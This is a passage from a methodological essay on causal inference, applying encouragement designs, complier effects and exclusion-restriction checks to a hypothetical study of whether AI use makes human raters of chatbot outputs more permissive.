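Finally, AI may make half the judges stricter and the other half more permissive by the same amount, in which case the average change is zero however large the dose. But the changes would vary more in the heavy-use arms than in the light-use arms, so their spread is worth comparing as well as their average.

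### When people choose their own dose

Many studies relate outcomes to how much people chose to use AI. This doesn't show what assigning people more use would do, even though the result can look like a dose-response curve. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference unusually clearly because it covers both assigned conditions and voluntary use. The study followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages, and randomly assigned whether each person used text or voice and what kind of topics they discussed. These conditions had no significant effects on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

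The random draw did not decide how much anyone used the chatbot, so a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that heavy use is harmful. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Adjusting for loneliness measured at the start only partly solves this, because people's lives change during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and use the chatbot more, without either change causing the other. *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a project summary from MIT Media Lab, notes that the design can't establish causation for factors such as duration of use.

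The same summary compares personal with non-personal conversations "at moderate usage levels". The type of conversation was randomly assigned, but people decide how much to use a chatbot after they know which type they have. If personal conversations discourage more reserved participants from using the chatbot, the moderate users in the two arms will be different sorts of people. Comparing everyone in one arm with everyone in the other avoids this problem.

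The same kinds of selection would affect overseers. A judge with a long backlog may turn to AI and also approve more borderline answers because she is in a hurry. Causation can also run the other way, with a judge who has become more tolerant of chatbots starting to use them more. In both cases the heaviest users would show the largest shift toward permissiveness, even if AI use had no effect on anyone's verdicts.

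Kirk and colleagues' data give some idea of how large such differences can be. People who were heavy AI users before the trial scored 11.4 points higher on sadness at the end of conversations than people who had rarely or never used AI, nearly twice the 6-point difference between the warm and cold versions of the chatbot. Earlier AI use may have made the heavy users more prone to attachment, or people prone to attachment may use more AI, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The version of the chatbot is the only plausible explanation for the 6-point difference, because versions were randomly assigned.

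Voluntary use is still worth recording. If Fang and colleagues had seen no relationship between use and loneliness, a large harmful effect would have been less likely, though not impossible. Patterns in voluntary use can also suggest which doses to assign in the next study.

### Arms that push in opposite directions

Suppose a random draw gives half of the judges an assistant that tends to argue for leniency when they discuss difficult cases, and the other half one that tends to argue for strictness. Over the year, verdicts become more permissive by 0.30 SD in the first group and 0.10 SD in the second. Apart from chance, background change should have affected both groups equally, so it can't explain the 0.20 SD difference between them.

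This design also makes an effect easier to detect. If the two assistants shift verdicts by equal amounts in opposite directions, the gap between their arms is twice the gap between either arm and a neutral one. The number of judges needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a quarter as many would be enough.

However, two arms are not enough to determine how much of the change was background. The average of 0.30 and 0.10 equals the background change only if the two assistants are equally persuasive, and people may be easier to push toward strictness than toward leniency, or the reverse. A third arm with a neutral assistant would let researchers measure the effect of each of the other assistants relative to the neutral one, though that arm's own change would still combine background change with any effect of the neutral assistant.

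Opposite arms can show that an AI is able to change judges' verdicts, but the result may not apply to most judges, whose assistants haven't been told to argue for leniency or strictness. Some judges may also work out what their assistant was told to argue and go along with it to please the researchers. This problem is smaller if the panel looks unrelated to the assistant, and the researchers can ask judges at the end what they thought the study was about.

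The experiment by Teng and colleagues on ratings of immoral acts resembles this design, but the direction of the chatbot's argument depended on the participant's first rating. The chatbot argued for a lower rating if the first was high and for a higher one if it was low. The direction was random only if the first rating was exactly 5, the middle of the nine-point scale.

Regression to the mean would move the ratings the same way. How far depends on how much of a rating is due to chance, such as the mood someone is in or how carefully they read the scenario. A standard formula for the expected second rating is

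average + reliability × (first rating − average)

If the average rating is 6 and the reliability is 0.8, someone who first gives an 8 will give about 7.6 the next time, and someone who first gives a 3 will give about 3.6. Even without a chatbot, the high rating becomes more lenient and the low rating stricter, which are the changes the chatbot was meant to produce.

Teng and colleagues address this in their supplementary analyses. They split the ratings from the control scenarios, which used a neutral chatbot, at 5 in the same way. They could then compare acts with high initial ratings that got an argument for leniency with those that got no argument, and do the same for acts with low initial ratings. Regression to the mean should affect both sides of each comparison about equally.

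Right after the conversation, only the ratings that the chatbot had argued about had changed significantly. They differed significantly from the matching controls for both leniency (p = 0.045) and strictness (p = 0.008), although the strictness comparison involved only about two dozen people. Regression is therefore not a good explanation for the immediate shifts, which makes sense because people who rate the same act twice within a few minutes probably remember their first rating.

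The two-week result is less secure. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the high-starting control ratings fell significantly, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression. The ratings that the chatbot had pushed toward leniency stayed about the same, and Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings must then have shrunk. Finding out how much of it was left after two weeks would require comparing their total change from the first rating to the last, and the supplementary analyses don't include that comparison.

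A change in values should also show up in related judgments, but the evidence on this is mixed. Participants rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Right after the conversations, these ratings had moved slightly in the direction the chatbot argued for, but two weeks later they did not differ significantly overall from those of the controls. Teng and colleagues note that the chatbot's instructions were about immorality, not punishment, and that psychologists regard the two as distinct judgments. Still, someone who has come to see an act as less wrong might be expected to want less punishment for it.

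Choosing the argument by coin toss for each scenario would have avoided the problem of regression. In a pilot study, the average ratings of these scenarios were between 4.6 and 4.9, so there was room to move people in either direction. With a coin toss, about half of the participants who gave high first ratings would have received an argument for strictness. If their ratings had stayed high or risen while the other half's fell, regression could not have explained the difference. In a study that lasts for months, the toss would have to assign each judge to one assistant for the whole period. The researchers would also be wise to keep these judges' everyday verdicts out of training data, since they would be trying to bias the judges.

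## Randomizing encouragement when AI use cannot be assigned

A dose study works only if judges keep to the amount of AI use they are assigned, and METR's trouble with developers who would not give up AI suggests that many judges would not. In an encouragement design, researchers encourage a randomly chosen group of judges to use AI, but every judge still decides whether to use it. Because the encouragement is random, researchers can, with a few assumptions, estimate the effect of AI on the judges who use it because they were encouraged to.

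### From exam preparation to AI

*Effects of Self-Study of Test Familiarization Materials for the Analytical Section* (Powers and Swinton, 1982) is an early example of the design. Powers and Swinton tested whether people could raise their scores on the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, by studying practice materials on their own. Researchers cannot make candidates study, and those who choose to study probably differ from the rest in ability and ambition. So Powers and Swinton mailed practice tests, explanations and advice to random samples of candidates four to five weeks before the exam, and encouraged random samples to study them. According to the journal version, *Effects of self-study for coachable test item types* (1984), 6,600 candidates received materials and about half received encouragement.

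Encouragement raised scores on two types of question and barely changed scores on a third. The exam later dropped the two types that had improved, and in a follow-up study, *The Impact of Self-Study on GRE Test Performance*, similar encouragement had no effect of practical importance. Studying may not help, or the encouragement may not have made people study more. To tell which explains a null result like this, researchers need a record of how much each group studied.

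Holland (1988), in *Causal Inference, Path Analysis and Recursive Structural Equations Models*, discussed this setup as an "encouragement design". It interested him as the simplest problem with both direct and indirect causation. Encouragement can raise a student's test score indirectly, by getting her to study, but it might also raise it directly, perhaps by making her more confident during the test.

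Researchers use encouragement designs when making people follow an assignment would be unethical or require very large incentives, according to EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of social scientists. In one of its examples, a random set of doctors received a letter urging them to give flu shots to patients at risk. The doctors could ignore the letter, and no patient lost access to a shot.

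For judges, the nudge could be a free account with a good chatbot, a small payment for each week they use it, a weekly reminder, or paid time to learn the tool. It could also make AI more convenient, for instance by opening a chatbot next to the judge's work screen. A single email is unlikely to be enough, because the nudge has to work for months.

Nudges can also reduce use. Researchers could pay judges a bonus for days without AI, install a browser extension that makes them wait half a minute before a chatbot opens, or give them an experienced colleague to consult instead. Discouragement becomes more useful as AI spreads. If 90% of judges already use AI, encouragement can raise that share by at most 10 percentage points, but discouragement could lower it by much more. Researchers could also encourage a random half of the judges and discourage the other half, which should produce a larger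 difference in AI use than either nudge alone.

### Compliers, always-users, never-users and defiers

If we treat AI use as a yes-or-no matter for now, a judge can respond to encouragement in four ways.

| Kind of judge | With encouragement | Without encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | Uses AI | Doesn't use AI |
| Always-user | Uses AI | Uses AI |
| Never-user | Doesn't use AI | Doesn't use AI |
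| Defier | Doesn't use AI | Uses AI |

These labels describe how a person responds to a particular encouragement, not fixed traits. A judge who ignores reminders but would use AI for $20 a week is a never-user in a study of reminders and a complier in a study of payments. EGAP makes the same point about phone calls and money, and concludes that studies using different encouragements estimate effects on different people.

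Researchers usually can't tell which kind an individual judge is, because they see her either with encouragement or without it. An encouraged judge who uses AI could be a complier or an always-user. But because encouragement is random, the encouraged and unencouraged groups should contain about the same mix of kinds, and researchers can work out that mix from the share of each group that uses AI.

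Suppose researchers encourage a random 2,600 of the 5,200 judges in the invented pool. Over the year, 80% of the encouraged judges use AI, compared with 50% of the others. If there are no defiers, anyone who uses AI without encouragement must be an always-user, so always-users make up 50% of the pool. Anyone who doesn't use it despite encouragement must be a never-user, so never-users make up another 20%. The remaining 30% are compliers.

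### Deriving the complier effect

Over the same year, verdicts on the fixed case panel become more permissive by 0.23 SD among the encouraged judges and 0.17 SD among the others. The difference of 0.06 SD is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being offered encouragement. It compares the groups as randomly assigned, regardless of whether the judges used AI. To estimate the effect of using AI, researchers divide this difference by the first stage, the rise in AI use that the encouragement produced.

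Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, showed when this division is valid. The encouragement must be unrelated to how judges' verdicts would turn out with and without AI. A random draw alone does not guarantee this, because it also requires the exclusion restriction, the assumption that encouragement changes verdicts only by changing AI use. The encouragement must have some effect on AI use, or we would be dividing by zero. It must not lead some judges to use AI and others to avoid it. This condition is called monotonicity, and here it means that there are no defiers. As in any comparison of this kind, one judge's encouragement must also not affect other judges' verdicts.

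Under these conditions the derivation takes only a few lines. Always-users use AI with or without encouragement, so encouragement makes no difference to their verdicts. The same holds for never-users, who don't use AI in either case. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from the compliers:

intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × average effect of AI on compliers

The users in the encouraged group are always-users and compliers, while the users in the other group are always-users only. So the difference in use between the groups equals the share of compliers:

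first stage = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30

Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the complier effect:

complier effect = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20 SD

Economists call this the local average treatment effect, and others call it the complier average causal effect. In the example, a year of AI use made the compliers 0.20 SD more permissive than they would have been without it. Background change affects both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one group's change from the other's. We can't estimate background change from the unencouraged group alone, because half of those judges used AI. The group's 0.17 SD change therefore combines background change with any effect AI had on the always-users.

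The whole pool's verdicts also moved by 0.20 SD, halfway between 0.23 and 0.17. The invented numbers happen to make this equal to the complier effect, but that does not mean AI caused the entire change.

Dividing by 0.30 increases the estimate and its chance error in the same proportion. With 2,600 judges in each group, the typical chance error in the 0.06 SD estimate is about 0.028 SD, which becomes about 0.09 SD for the complier effect. Both estimates are a little over twice their error, so the evidence that AI had any effect is equally modest before and after the division.

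Even when encouragement is randomized, comparing everyone who used AI with everyone who didn't can give a badly wrong estimate of its effect. EGAP's guide illustrates this with a simulation of 100 people. Treatment raises each complier's outcome from 0 to 50. Ten people never take the treatment and score 100, and ten always take it and score 0. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect of 40 by the complier share of 0.8 gives the correct effect for compliers, 50. The direct comparison gives only 20, because the average outcome is 40 among people who took the treatment and 20 among those who didn't.

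### Whose verdicts the estimate describes

The complier effect does not measure how AI changes always-users, who are half of the invented pool and probably include its most enthusiastic users. If AI changes enthusiasts more than other people, the effect on an average user is larger than 0.20 SD. It could also be smaller, since people who used AI heavily before the study may have already changed as much as they are going to. Compliers can also be a small minority. According to EGAP, they made up only 6% of the population in a well-known study of how having children affects mothers' work.

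Researchers can't identify individual compliers, but they can describe them as a group by measuring the first stage separately for different kinds of judges. Suppose new and experienced judges each make up half of the pool. If encouragement raises AI use by 45 points among new judges and 15 points among experienced ones, the average is still 30, but three-quarters of the compliers are new judges. An effect estimated mostly from new judges may not hold for people who have been rating AI outputs for years.

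Researchers can also check whether compliers and always-users give different verdicts when they use AI. Unencouraged judges who use AI are all always-users, so researchers can observe that group's average verdict directly. Encouraged judges who use AI are a mix of always-users and compliers in a known ratio of 50 to 30, so researchers can subtract the always-users' part to get the compliers' average verdict with AI. EGAP suggests this comparison and a similar one between never-users and compliers who don't use AI. If compliers give similar verdicts to always-users with AI and to never-users without it, it's somewhat more plausible that AI affects the groups similarly. This is still a guess, because researchers never see always-users without AI.

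Discouraging AI use would produce direct evidence about some of the people who use it with or without encouragement. A judge who uses AI whether or not she gets reminders may stop if offered a bonus, and she then counts as someone whose use responds to the bonus. If a study of reminders estimates an effect of 0.20 SD and a study of bonuses estimates 0.35 SD, both could be correct, because they may describe different judges.

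### When AI use is a matter of degree

Few judges would fit neatly into the categories of user and non-user. One may ask a chatbot a question twice a month while another discusses every difficult case with it. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, extended the method to treatments that vary in amount. Researchers still divide the difference in outcomes, but now by the difference in average dose. If encouragement lowers nobody's dose and the other conditions hold, the result is a weighted average of the effects of individual steps up in dose:

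effect per level = w₁ × E₁ + w₂ × E₂ + … + w_J × E_J

where

w_j = p_j / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_J)

Here p_j is the share of judges whom encouragement moves from below level j to level j or higher. E_j is the average effect, on those judges, of going from level j − 1 to level j. The weights add up to 1, and a step gets more weight if encouragement moves more judges across it. A judge who goes up two levels counts in both steps.

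Suppose the researchers had recorded AI use in the invented pool as none (0), light (1) or heavy (2), and the first stage of 0.30 was a rise in the average score on this scale, not in the share of users.

| Step | Share of judges moved | Effect of the step | Contribution to the difference in verdicts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to light use | 20% | 0.10 SD | 0.02 SD | 2/3 |
| Light to heavy use | 10% | 0.40 SD | 0.04 SD | 1/3 |

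The contributions again add up to 0.06 SD, and the average dose rises by 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 levels. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.20 SD, as does the formula: 2/3 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.20. But neither step has an effect of 0.20 SD here. The effects are 0.10 SD for the step to light use and 0.40 SD for the step from light to heavy use. The estimate falls between these effects, at a point that depends on who responded to the encouragement.

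Researchers can calculate the weights from the data. If encouragement raises the share of judges who reach at least light use by 20 percentage points, and the share who reach heavy use by 10, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. But researchers can't recover the separate effects of 0.10 and 0.40 SD, because many other pairs would also give a weighted average of 0.20. A second kind of encouragement that mainly moved light users to heavy use would help separate the two effects, provided each step has about the same effect on people who respond to the first encouragement as on those who respond to the second.

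Angrist and Imbens showed how much this can matter in a study of schooling and earnings. American men born early in the year started school at an older age, so they could legally drop out with slightly less schooling. Among men born in the 1920s, average education differed by 0.18 years between those born in the first and last quarters of the year. Dividing the difference in their earnings by this figure gave an estimate that a year of school raises earnings by 5.3%. The same calculation gave 8.9% for men born in the 1930s. The estimates may differ because they gave weight to different years of school. Both put most weight on years 8 to 12, but men who had gone on to college counted for more in the later group, and the last year of college tends to raise earnings more than a year of high school. The difference may also be due to chance, since each estimate had a standard error of about 2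 percentage points.

Coding a graded dose as yes or no can inflate the estimate. If the researchers in the example count any AI use as "yes", the first stage is only 0.20, and the estimate becomes 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30 SD. If they count only heavy use, it becomes 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 SD, which is more than the two steps' effects combined. This happens because the numerator still includes every change in verdicts, while the denominator leaves out some of the changes in use that caused them.

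Angrist and Imbens proved that the inflation factor is the rise in average dose divided by the rise in the share coded "yes". In the example, it is 1.5 for any use and 3 for heavy use. It equals 1 only if everyone whose use changes because of encouragement moves up one level, across the chosen cutoff. The sign of the estimate stays correct.

The same problem could affect the original calculation, in which 80% and 50% of judges used AI. A free subscription would probably lead many existing users to use AI more, and some of the 0.06 SD would then come from always-users. Dividing by the 0.30 rise in the share of users would attribute all of it to the compliers. A study should therefore record hours or messages for every judge, including use at home if the judge agrees to share it.

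### How far recent trials have raised AI use

A study of overseers needs a large enough first stage, which is the rise in AI use that the encouragement produces. Recent trials in other fields give some idea of what is achievable. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reported the largest rise among them. In its experiment, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay. Half the sessions allowed AI, and students in those sessions had a logged-in ChatGPT account already open on their computers. The other half forbade AI, so the experiment went further than encouragement. Even so, about 30% of the students who could use AI did not.

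*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer-service agents at Alibaba. For four weeks, a random half saw AI suggestions beside each customer chat and could send, edit or ignore the suggestions. In *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a random half of the patients booked with participating doctors at a Chinese hospital got access to a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot usually warned about medicines but readily recommended diagnostic tests.

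| Trial | Rise in AI use | Effect of the offer | Effect of use on compliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | 65.9 percentage points | Test scores up 0.28 SD | Up 0.41 SD |
| Ni and colleagues | 22.8 points, as a share of each agent's daily chats | Customer ratings up 0.042 points out of 5 | Up 0.184 points |
| Chen and colleagues | 17 points | Visits ending in a prescription down 4.6 points | Down 27 points |

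These trials measured what students learned, how customers rated the service, and which prescriptions and tests patients received, but not values. They do show how much the first stage can vary and how much it matters. In the hospital, only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so the estimated effects of use are about six times the estimated effects of the offer, and any error in the estimates for the offer is also multiplied by about six.

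The first stage also depends on how researchers measure AI use. The 65.9 points in the student trial come from the ChatGPT accounts' records. When Contractor and Reyes asked the students whether they had used AI, the rise was 60.9 points. Dividing the same effect of encouragement on the outcome by the lower figure would make the complier effect about 8% larger. With a small first stage, a gap of 5 points would change the estimate far more.

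Alibaba's trial had a graded dose because agents could use AI in any share of their chats. Access raised that share by 25.4 percentage points across all working days, and by the 22.8 points shown in the table on days when customers left ratings. The complier effect of 0.184 points is for going from AI in none of an agent's chats to AI in all of them. Only 6.2% of the agents with access used AI in all their chats, and 17.9% never used it. The estimate is therefore extrapolated from mostly partial use, and it's accurate for full use only if each additional chat with AI has about the same effect.

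The average also combined agents whose ratings changed in different directions. Agents whose customers had rated them lowest before the trial used AI in 39.3% of their chats, and access raised their ratings by 0.812 points. The highest-rated fifth used it in 18.3%, and their ratings fell by 0.283 points. Because the lowest-rated agents increased their use more, they counted for more in the average. Similarly, if the overseers who are least sure of their own verdicts take up AI most readily, the complier effect will mostly describe them.

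These first stages may be hard to match among overseers. In all three trials, the comparison group had little or no access to the AI in question, so almost any use by the other group widened the gap in use between the groups. But judges can open a chatbot whenever they like. A judge who receives a free account may also switch to it from one she already had. She would look like a new user in the account's records, although her exposure had barely changed. The first stage should therefore measure total AI use rather than use of the tool the study provided.

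The gap between the two groups also has to last. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended, so the gap in access closed after four weeks. An employer will not want to keep a tool that seems to work from half its staff for a year. An advantage of encouraging use through payments or reminders is that both groups can have the tool from the start.

### When a push toward AI puts people off

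Monotonicity was easy to satisfy in these trials, because a person without access to a tool cannot use it. The assumption is less likely to hold when both groups can use AI, since encouragement may make some judges use it less. A daily reminder can irritate a judge until she stops using the chatbot. An offer of payment may make a judge suspect that her employer wants to train her replacement. A training session on the model's mistakes could lead beginners to use it more while making heavy users more cautious.

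An older trial shows that an invitation to use AI can backfire. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) offered GPT-4 access to a random 60% of 5,831 students in a free online programming course. They announced it by email, with an introduction that described the benefits but also warned of made-up answers, possible harm to learning and unsettling responses. Only 14.2% of these students tried it before the optional exam, and the offer lowered the share who took the exam by 4.3 percentage points, to 44.1%. But among students from the least developed countries, 42.3% of those offered access took the exam, compared with 27.5% of the others. That result rests on 180 students and was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

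These students were not strictly defiers, because the comparison group could not use the course's GPT-4. Participation in the course fell, not the use of AI. But a similar email could plausibly lead a judge who already used a chatbot to stop.

With defiers in the pool, the calculation gives a weighted difference between the effect on compliers and the effect on defiers, which, as de Chaisemartin (2017) warns, can be very misleading. Suppose the invented pool contains 35% compliers, 5% defiers, 45% always-users and 15% never-users. The shares who use AI are still 80% with encouragement and 50% without it, so nothing in these two figures gives the defiers away. If AI makes compliers 0.20 SD more permissive and defiers 0.60 SD more permissive, the intention-to-treat effect is

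0.35 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.04 SD

and dividing by 0.30 gives about 0.13 SD, which is smaller than the effect on either group. If AI has no effect on defiers, the result is 0.23 SD, which is larger than the effect on either. In extreme cases, as Imbens and Angrist point out, the difference between the groups can be zero or negative even though AI moves every judge in the same direction.

The size of this error depends on how much AI's effect on defiers differs from its effect on compliers. If AI moved both groups by 0.20 SD, compliers would contribute 0.07 SD and defiers 0.01 SD, and dividing the difference by 0.30 would give the correct 0.20 SD. *Defying the LATE?* proposes replacing the assumption that there are no defiers with a weaker one, that some compliers match the defiers in number and in what their outcomes would be with and without treatment. These two groups cancel out, and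 the estimate is correct for the remaining compliers. In the example where AI moves defiers by 0.60 SD, the matching compliers would have to make up 5% of the pool. The estimate of 0.13 SD would then be correct for the remaining compliers, who make up 30% of the pool. Researchers can't confirm this assumption from the data either, but it's easier to believe than a complete absence of defiers.

Monotonicity is most doubtful when the encouragement involves another person's judgment. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen applicants for a social program. One may admit more people overall, but if the officials weigh several criteria differently, the stricter one will admit some applicants whom the other would reject. An overseer study would have the same problem if it randomly assigned judges to two team leaders, one keener on AI than the other. The keener leader might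 encourage AI use for research and discourage it for difficult moral cases, while the other did the opposite. Average use would be higher under the keener leader, but some judges would use AI less than they would have under the other.

A graded measure of AI use can reveal some cases where encouragement lowers use. If encouragement never lowers anyone's use, the share of judges above any given level of use must be at least as high in the encouraged group, apart from chance. Angrist and Imbens found the corresponding pattern in their schooling data. If encouraged judges were more likely to use AI at all but less likely to use it for ten hours a week, some heavy users must have cut back. Passing the test doesn't rule out defiers, because compliers can outnumber them at every level.

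Researchers can repeat the test separately for judges grouped by how much they used AI before the study. If encouragement raises use by 40 points among people who had rarely used AI and lowers it by 5 points among daily users, the average will still show a clear increase, but the daily users must include defiers. A pilot would reveal this before the main study. The researchers could then encourage only people who rarely use AI, and test a nudge toward less use among the daily users.

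## When the encouragement itself changes verdicts

The estimate of the complier effect is correct only if the exclusion restriction holds, meaning that encouragement changes verdicts only by changing AI use. But encouraged judges get messages, money or tools that the others don't, and any of these could change how they judge.

### Routes that bypass AI use

Suppose a developer offers half its judges a free chatbot account, an hour of training and $20 for each week they use the chatbot, and sends them weekly reminders. A judge who never uses the chatbot still learns that her employer thinks well of AI, and she may guess that it would welcome more lenient verdicts on chatbots. The reminders also keep AI on her mind, which may make her think harder about panel cases such as the tenant's threatening letter.

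Encouragement can also change verdicts less obviously, through workload. If managers send different cases to everyone who has an account, whether or not they use it, the share of clear violations changes. That alone can shift verdicts, which would violate the exclusion restriction. But if a judge sees different cases because using AI makes her faster, the resulting shift is an effect of AI use, and the restriction still holds.

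Payments can bias the estimate even when they don't change what people do. *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* (Jones, 2015) gives the example of a random tuition subsidy used to estimate how college affects earnings. The subsidy makes a student who would have gone to college anyway richer, so she may later choose to work less. Her lower earnings then reduce the estimated effect of college. Similarly, always-users in an overseer study would collect $20 a week for something they already do. Penalties can also affect people whose behavior they don't change. If a browser extension delays the chatbot, an always-user waits every time, and her irritation may lead her to judge the chatbots in the panel more harshly.

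### The flu reminders

A flu-shot trial like the one in EGAP's guide shows how hard it can be to tell the effect of the treatment from the effect of the encouragement. At a primary-care practice attached to a large public hospital, randomly chosen doctors received computer-generated reminders when patients with appointments were eligible for a flu shot. In *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*, Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000) reanalyzed the records of 2,893 patients from 1980, a year with a severe flu epidemic.

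Among patients whose doctors got reminders, 30.7% had the shot, compared with 19.0% of the others. That winter, 7.8% of the first group and 9.2% of the second went to the hospital with respiratory problems. If the reminders worked only by increasing vaccination, the effect on compliers was

(9.2 − 7.8) / (30.7 − 19.0) = 1.4 / 11.7 ≈ 12 percentage points

But only 8.5% of patients were hospitalized. A reduction of 12 points is possible only if at least 12% of the compliers would have gone to the hospital without the shot, so they would have to be sicker than average. Chance may also have inflated the figure, because the 1.4-point difference was only about 1.4 times its chance error. When Hirano and colleagues used a statistical model that keeps every group's hospitalization rate between 0% and 100%, the estimated reduction fell to 8.2 points, from 12.1% of compliers hospitalized without the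 shot to 3.9% with it. By that estimate, the shot would have prevented about two-thirds of the compliers' hospitalizations.

The researchers who ran the trial had concluded that greater use of the vaccine most likely explained the difference. Hirano and colleagues doubted this because the reminder could also have prompted doctors to do other things, such as advise patients on avoiding infection or give the shot earlier in the season. This seemed most likely for patients who would have had the shot anyway, since they tended to be older and more of them had chronic lung disease. It seemed less likely for patients who would not have had the shot in either case, because they and their doctors probably weren't worried about flu.

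A second run of the model allowed the reminder to affect the always-vaccinated patients directly. Those patients seemed to benefit at least as much as the compliers, with hospitalizations down by 5.3 points compared with 3.7. Always-vaccinated patients made up 19% of the sample and compliers about 12%. On these estimates, roughly 1.0 of the 1.4-point drop came from people whose vaccination the reminder had not changed.

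These estimates are very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points for the always-vaccinated and 7.8 points for the compliers. The estimates also depend on the model's assumptions, because nobody can tell which vaccinated patients in the reminder group would have had the shot anyway. The reanalysis therefore doesn't prove that the reminders worked directly, and it is no reason to think that flu shots are useless. But the trial's data fit both explanations, which can't be seen from the simple division.

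### How a small direct effect grows

Let g be the average change in verdicts that the encouragement causes by any route other than AI use. Then

intention-to-treat effect = first stage × complier effect + g

and dividing by the first stage gives

estimate = complier effect + g / first stage

In the invented pool of 5,200 judges, the first stage is 0.30 and the estimate is 0.20 SD. If g, the encouragement's direct effect on verdicts, is 0.02 SD, it adds 0.02 / 0.30 = 0.067 SD to the estimate, and the true complier effect is about 0.133 SD. If g is 0.06 SD, it accounts for the entire estimate, and AI had no effect on the compliers. If one SD is 2 points on the ten-point scale, 0.06 SD is only 0.12 points, about the average increase if one judge in eight scored every case a point higher to please her employer.

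Jones shows that if the encouragement directly changes the verdicts of always-users only, as the $20 payment might, the error is the effect on those verdicts multiplied by the ratio of always-users to compliers. In the invented pool that ratio is 50 to 30, so a payment that makes always-users 0.03 SD more permissive adds 0.05 SD to the estimate.

Recruiting more judges reduces chance error but not this error. A larger first stage does reduce it, but paying judges more to enlarge the first stage may not help. Jones points out that a subsidy large enough to persuade many people also tends to have a larger direct effect on those who needed no persuading.

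### Checking one nudge against another

One defence is a placebo encouragement, which promotes a tool without AI, such as a note-taking app. Judges in the placebo group get the same payments, reminders and hours of training as judges encouraged to use AI. The effects of the money and attention should then be about the same in both groups and cancel out. This removes the need to measure g, which would be hard because a direct effect of 0.02 SD is smaller than the chance error of 0.028 SD in a comparison of two groups of 2,600.

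However, a placebo doesn't cancel the message that the employer likes AI, because only the group encouraged to use the chatbot receives it. The employer could send all judges the same statement of its views on AI, but paying people to use a chatbot would still send a stronger signal. The placebo tool must also not affect verdicts. A searchable archive of past rating decisions would be a poor choice, since reading it could change a judge's standards.

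Jones proposes a similar check for money alone, giving a separate random group the same amount in cash with no conditions. The change in this group's verdicts estimates the effect of the payment, provided the cash doesn't change their use of AI. Some judges might spend it on a chatbot subscription, so researchers would need to record AI use in this group too. An unconditional gift may also affect people differently from a payment they have to earn.

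Researchers can also compare two encouragements. If both change verdicts only through AI use, and AI affects both sets of compliers equally, they should give the same estimate of AI's effect. Suppose the payment raises AI use by 30 points and verdicts by 0.06 SD, which implies a complier effect of 0.20 SD. If opening a chatbot beside the work screen raises AI use by 10 points, it should then raise verdicts by 0.02 SD. A rise of 0.05 SD would imply a complier effect of 0.50 SD. Either at least one encouragement affects verdicts directly, or the people who respond to a convenient chatbot are more easily influenced than those who respond to money, but the two estimates alone can't show which.

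Estimates from two nudges can also agree and be wrong if both nudges have the same flaw. Suppose the employer encourages one group to use AI and discourages another. Encouragement suggests that the employer likes AI, which may make judges more permissive, while discouragement suggests that it has doubts, which may make them stricter. If the two nudges are equally strong, the change in AI use and the direct effect on verdicts both reverse sign, so the error in the estimate is the same. The second nudge should therefore come with a different message, or preferably none.

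### Judges whose AI use cannot change

Some judges may be unable to turn off an AI assistant built into their rating software. If we count AI use as yes or no, encouragement can't change whether these judges use AI, so any effect it has on their verdicts must be direct. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, call checking for an effect in such a group a zero-first-stage test. They describe how this test cast doubt on using quarter of birth to study schooling and earnings, the approach behind Angrist and Imbens's estimates. Earnings also varied with quarter of birth among men born in the nineteenth century, whom the compulsory schooling laws did not affect.

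Van Kippersluis and Rietveld also use the test result to correct the estimate. In one of their examples, economists had treated being Catholic as a nudge toward attending a Catholic high school. By the standard calculation, attending one raised the chance of graduating by 25 percentage points. But Catholic students also did better among public-school eighth graders, almost none of whom went on to Catholic high schools. Subtracting this direct effect reduced the estimate from 25 points to about 1.

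The correction assumes that the direct effect is the same in the special group as in everyone else, which can easily be wrong. In the flu trial, the reminders may have helped patients who would have been vaccinated anyway and done nothing for those who would never have got the vaccine. A check on patients who couldn't have the vaccine, perhaps because of an allergy, would then have found no direct effect and wrongly reassured the researchers. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld consider the assumption most believable when something outside people's control fixes their treatment. They also stress that the test can never verify the exclusion restriction.

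The sample may also be too small. If 500 judges have the built-in assistant and researchers encourage half of them, the standard error of the estimated direct effect is about 0.09 SD. A direct effect of only 0.06 SD would account for the whole result, so finding no significant effect among these judges would be weak evidence against one. A reminder may also lead these judges to use the assistant more, which would change their dose.

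### Stating how large the direct effect could be

If researchers can't rule out a direct effect, they can give a range of sizes they think plausible and report results across it. *Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) presents practical methods for this. In the invented example, if g could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.02 SD, the estimate of the complier effect runs from 0.133 to 0.267 SD, before allowing for chance.

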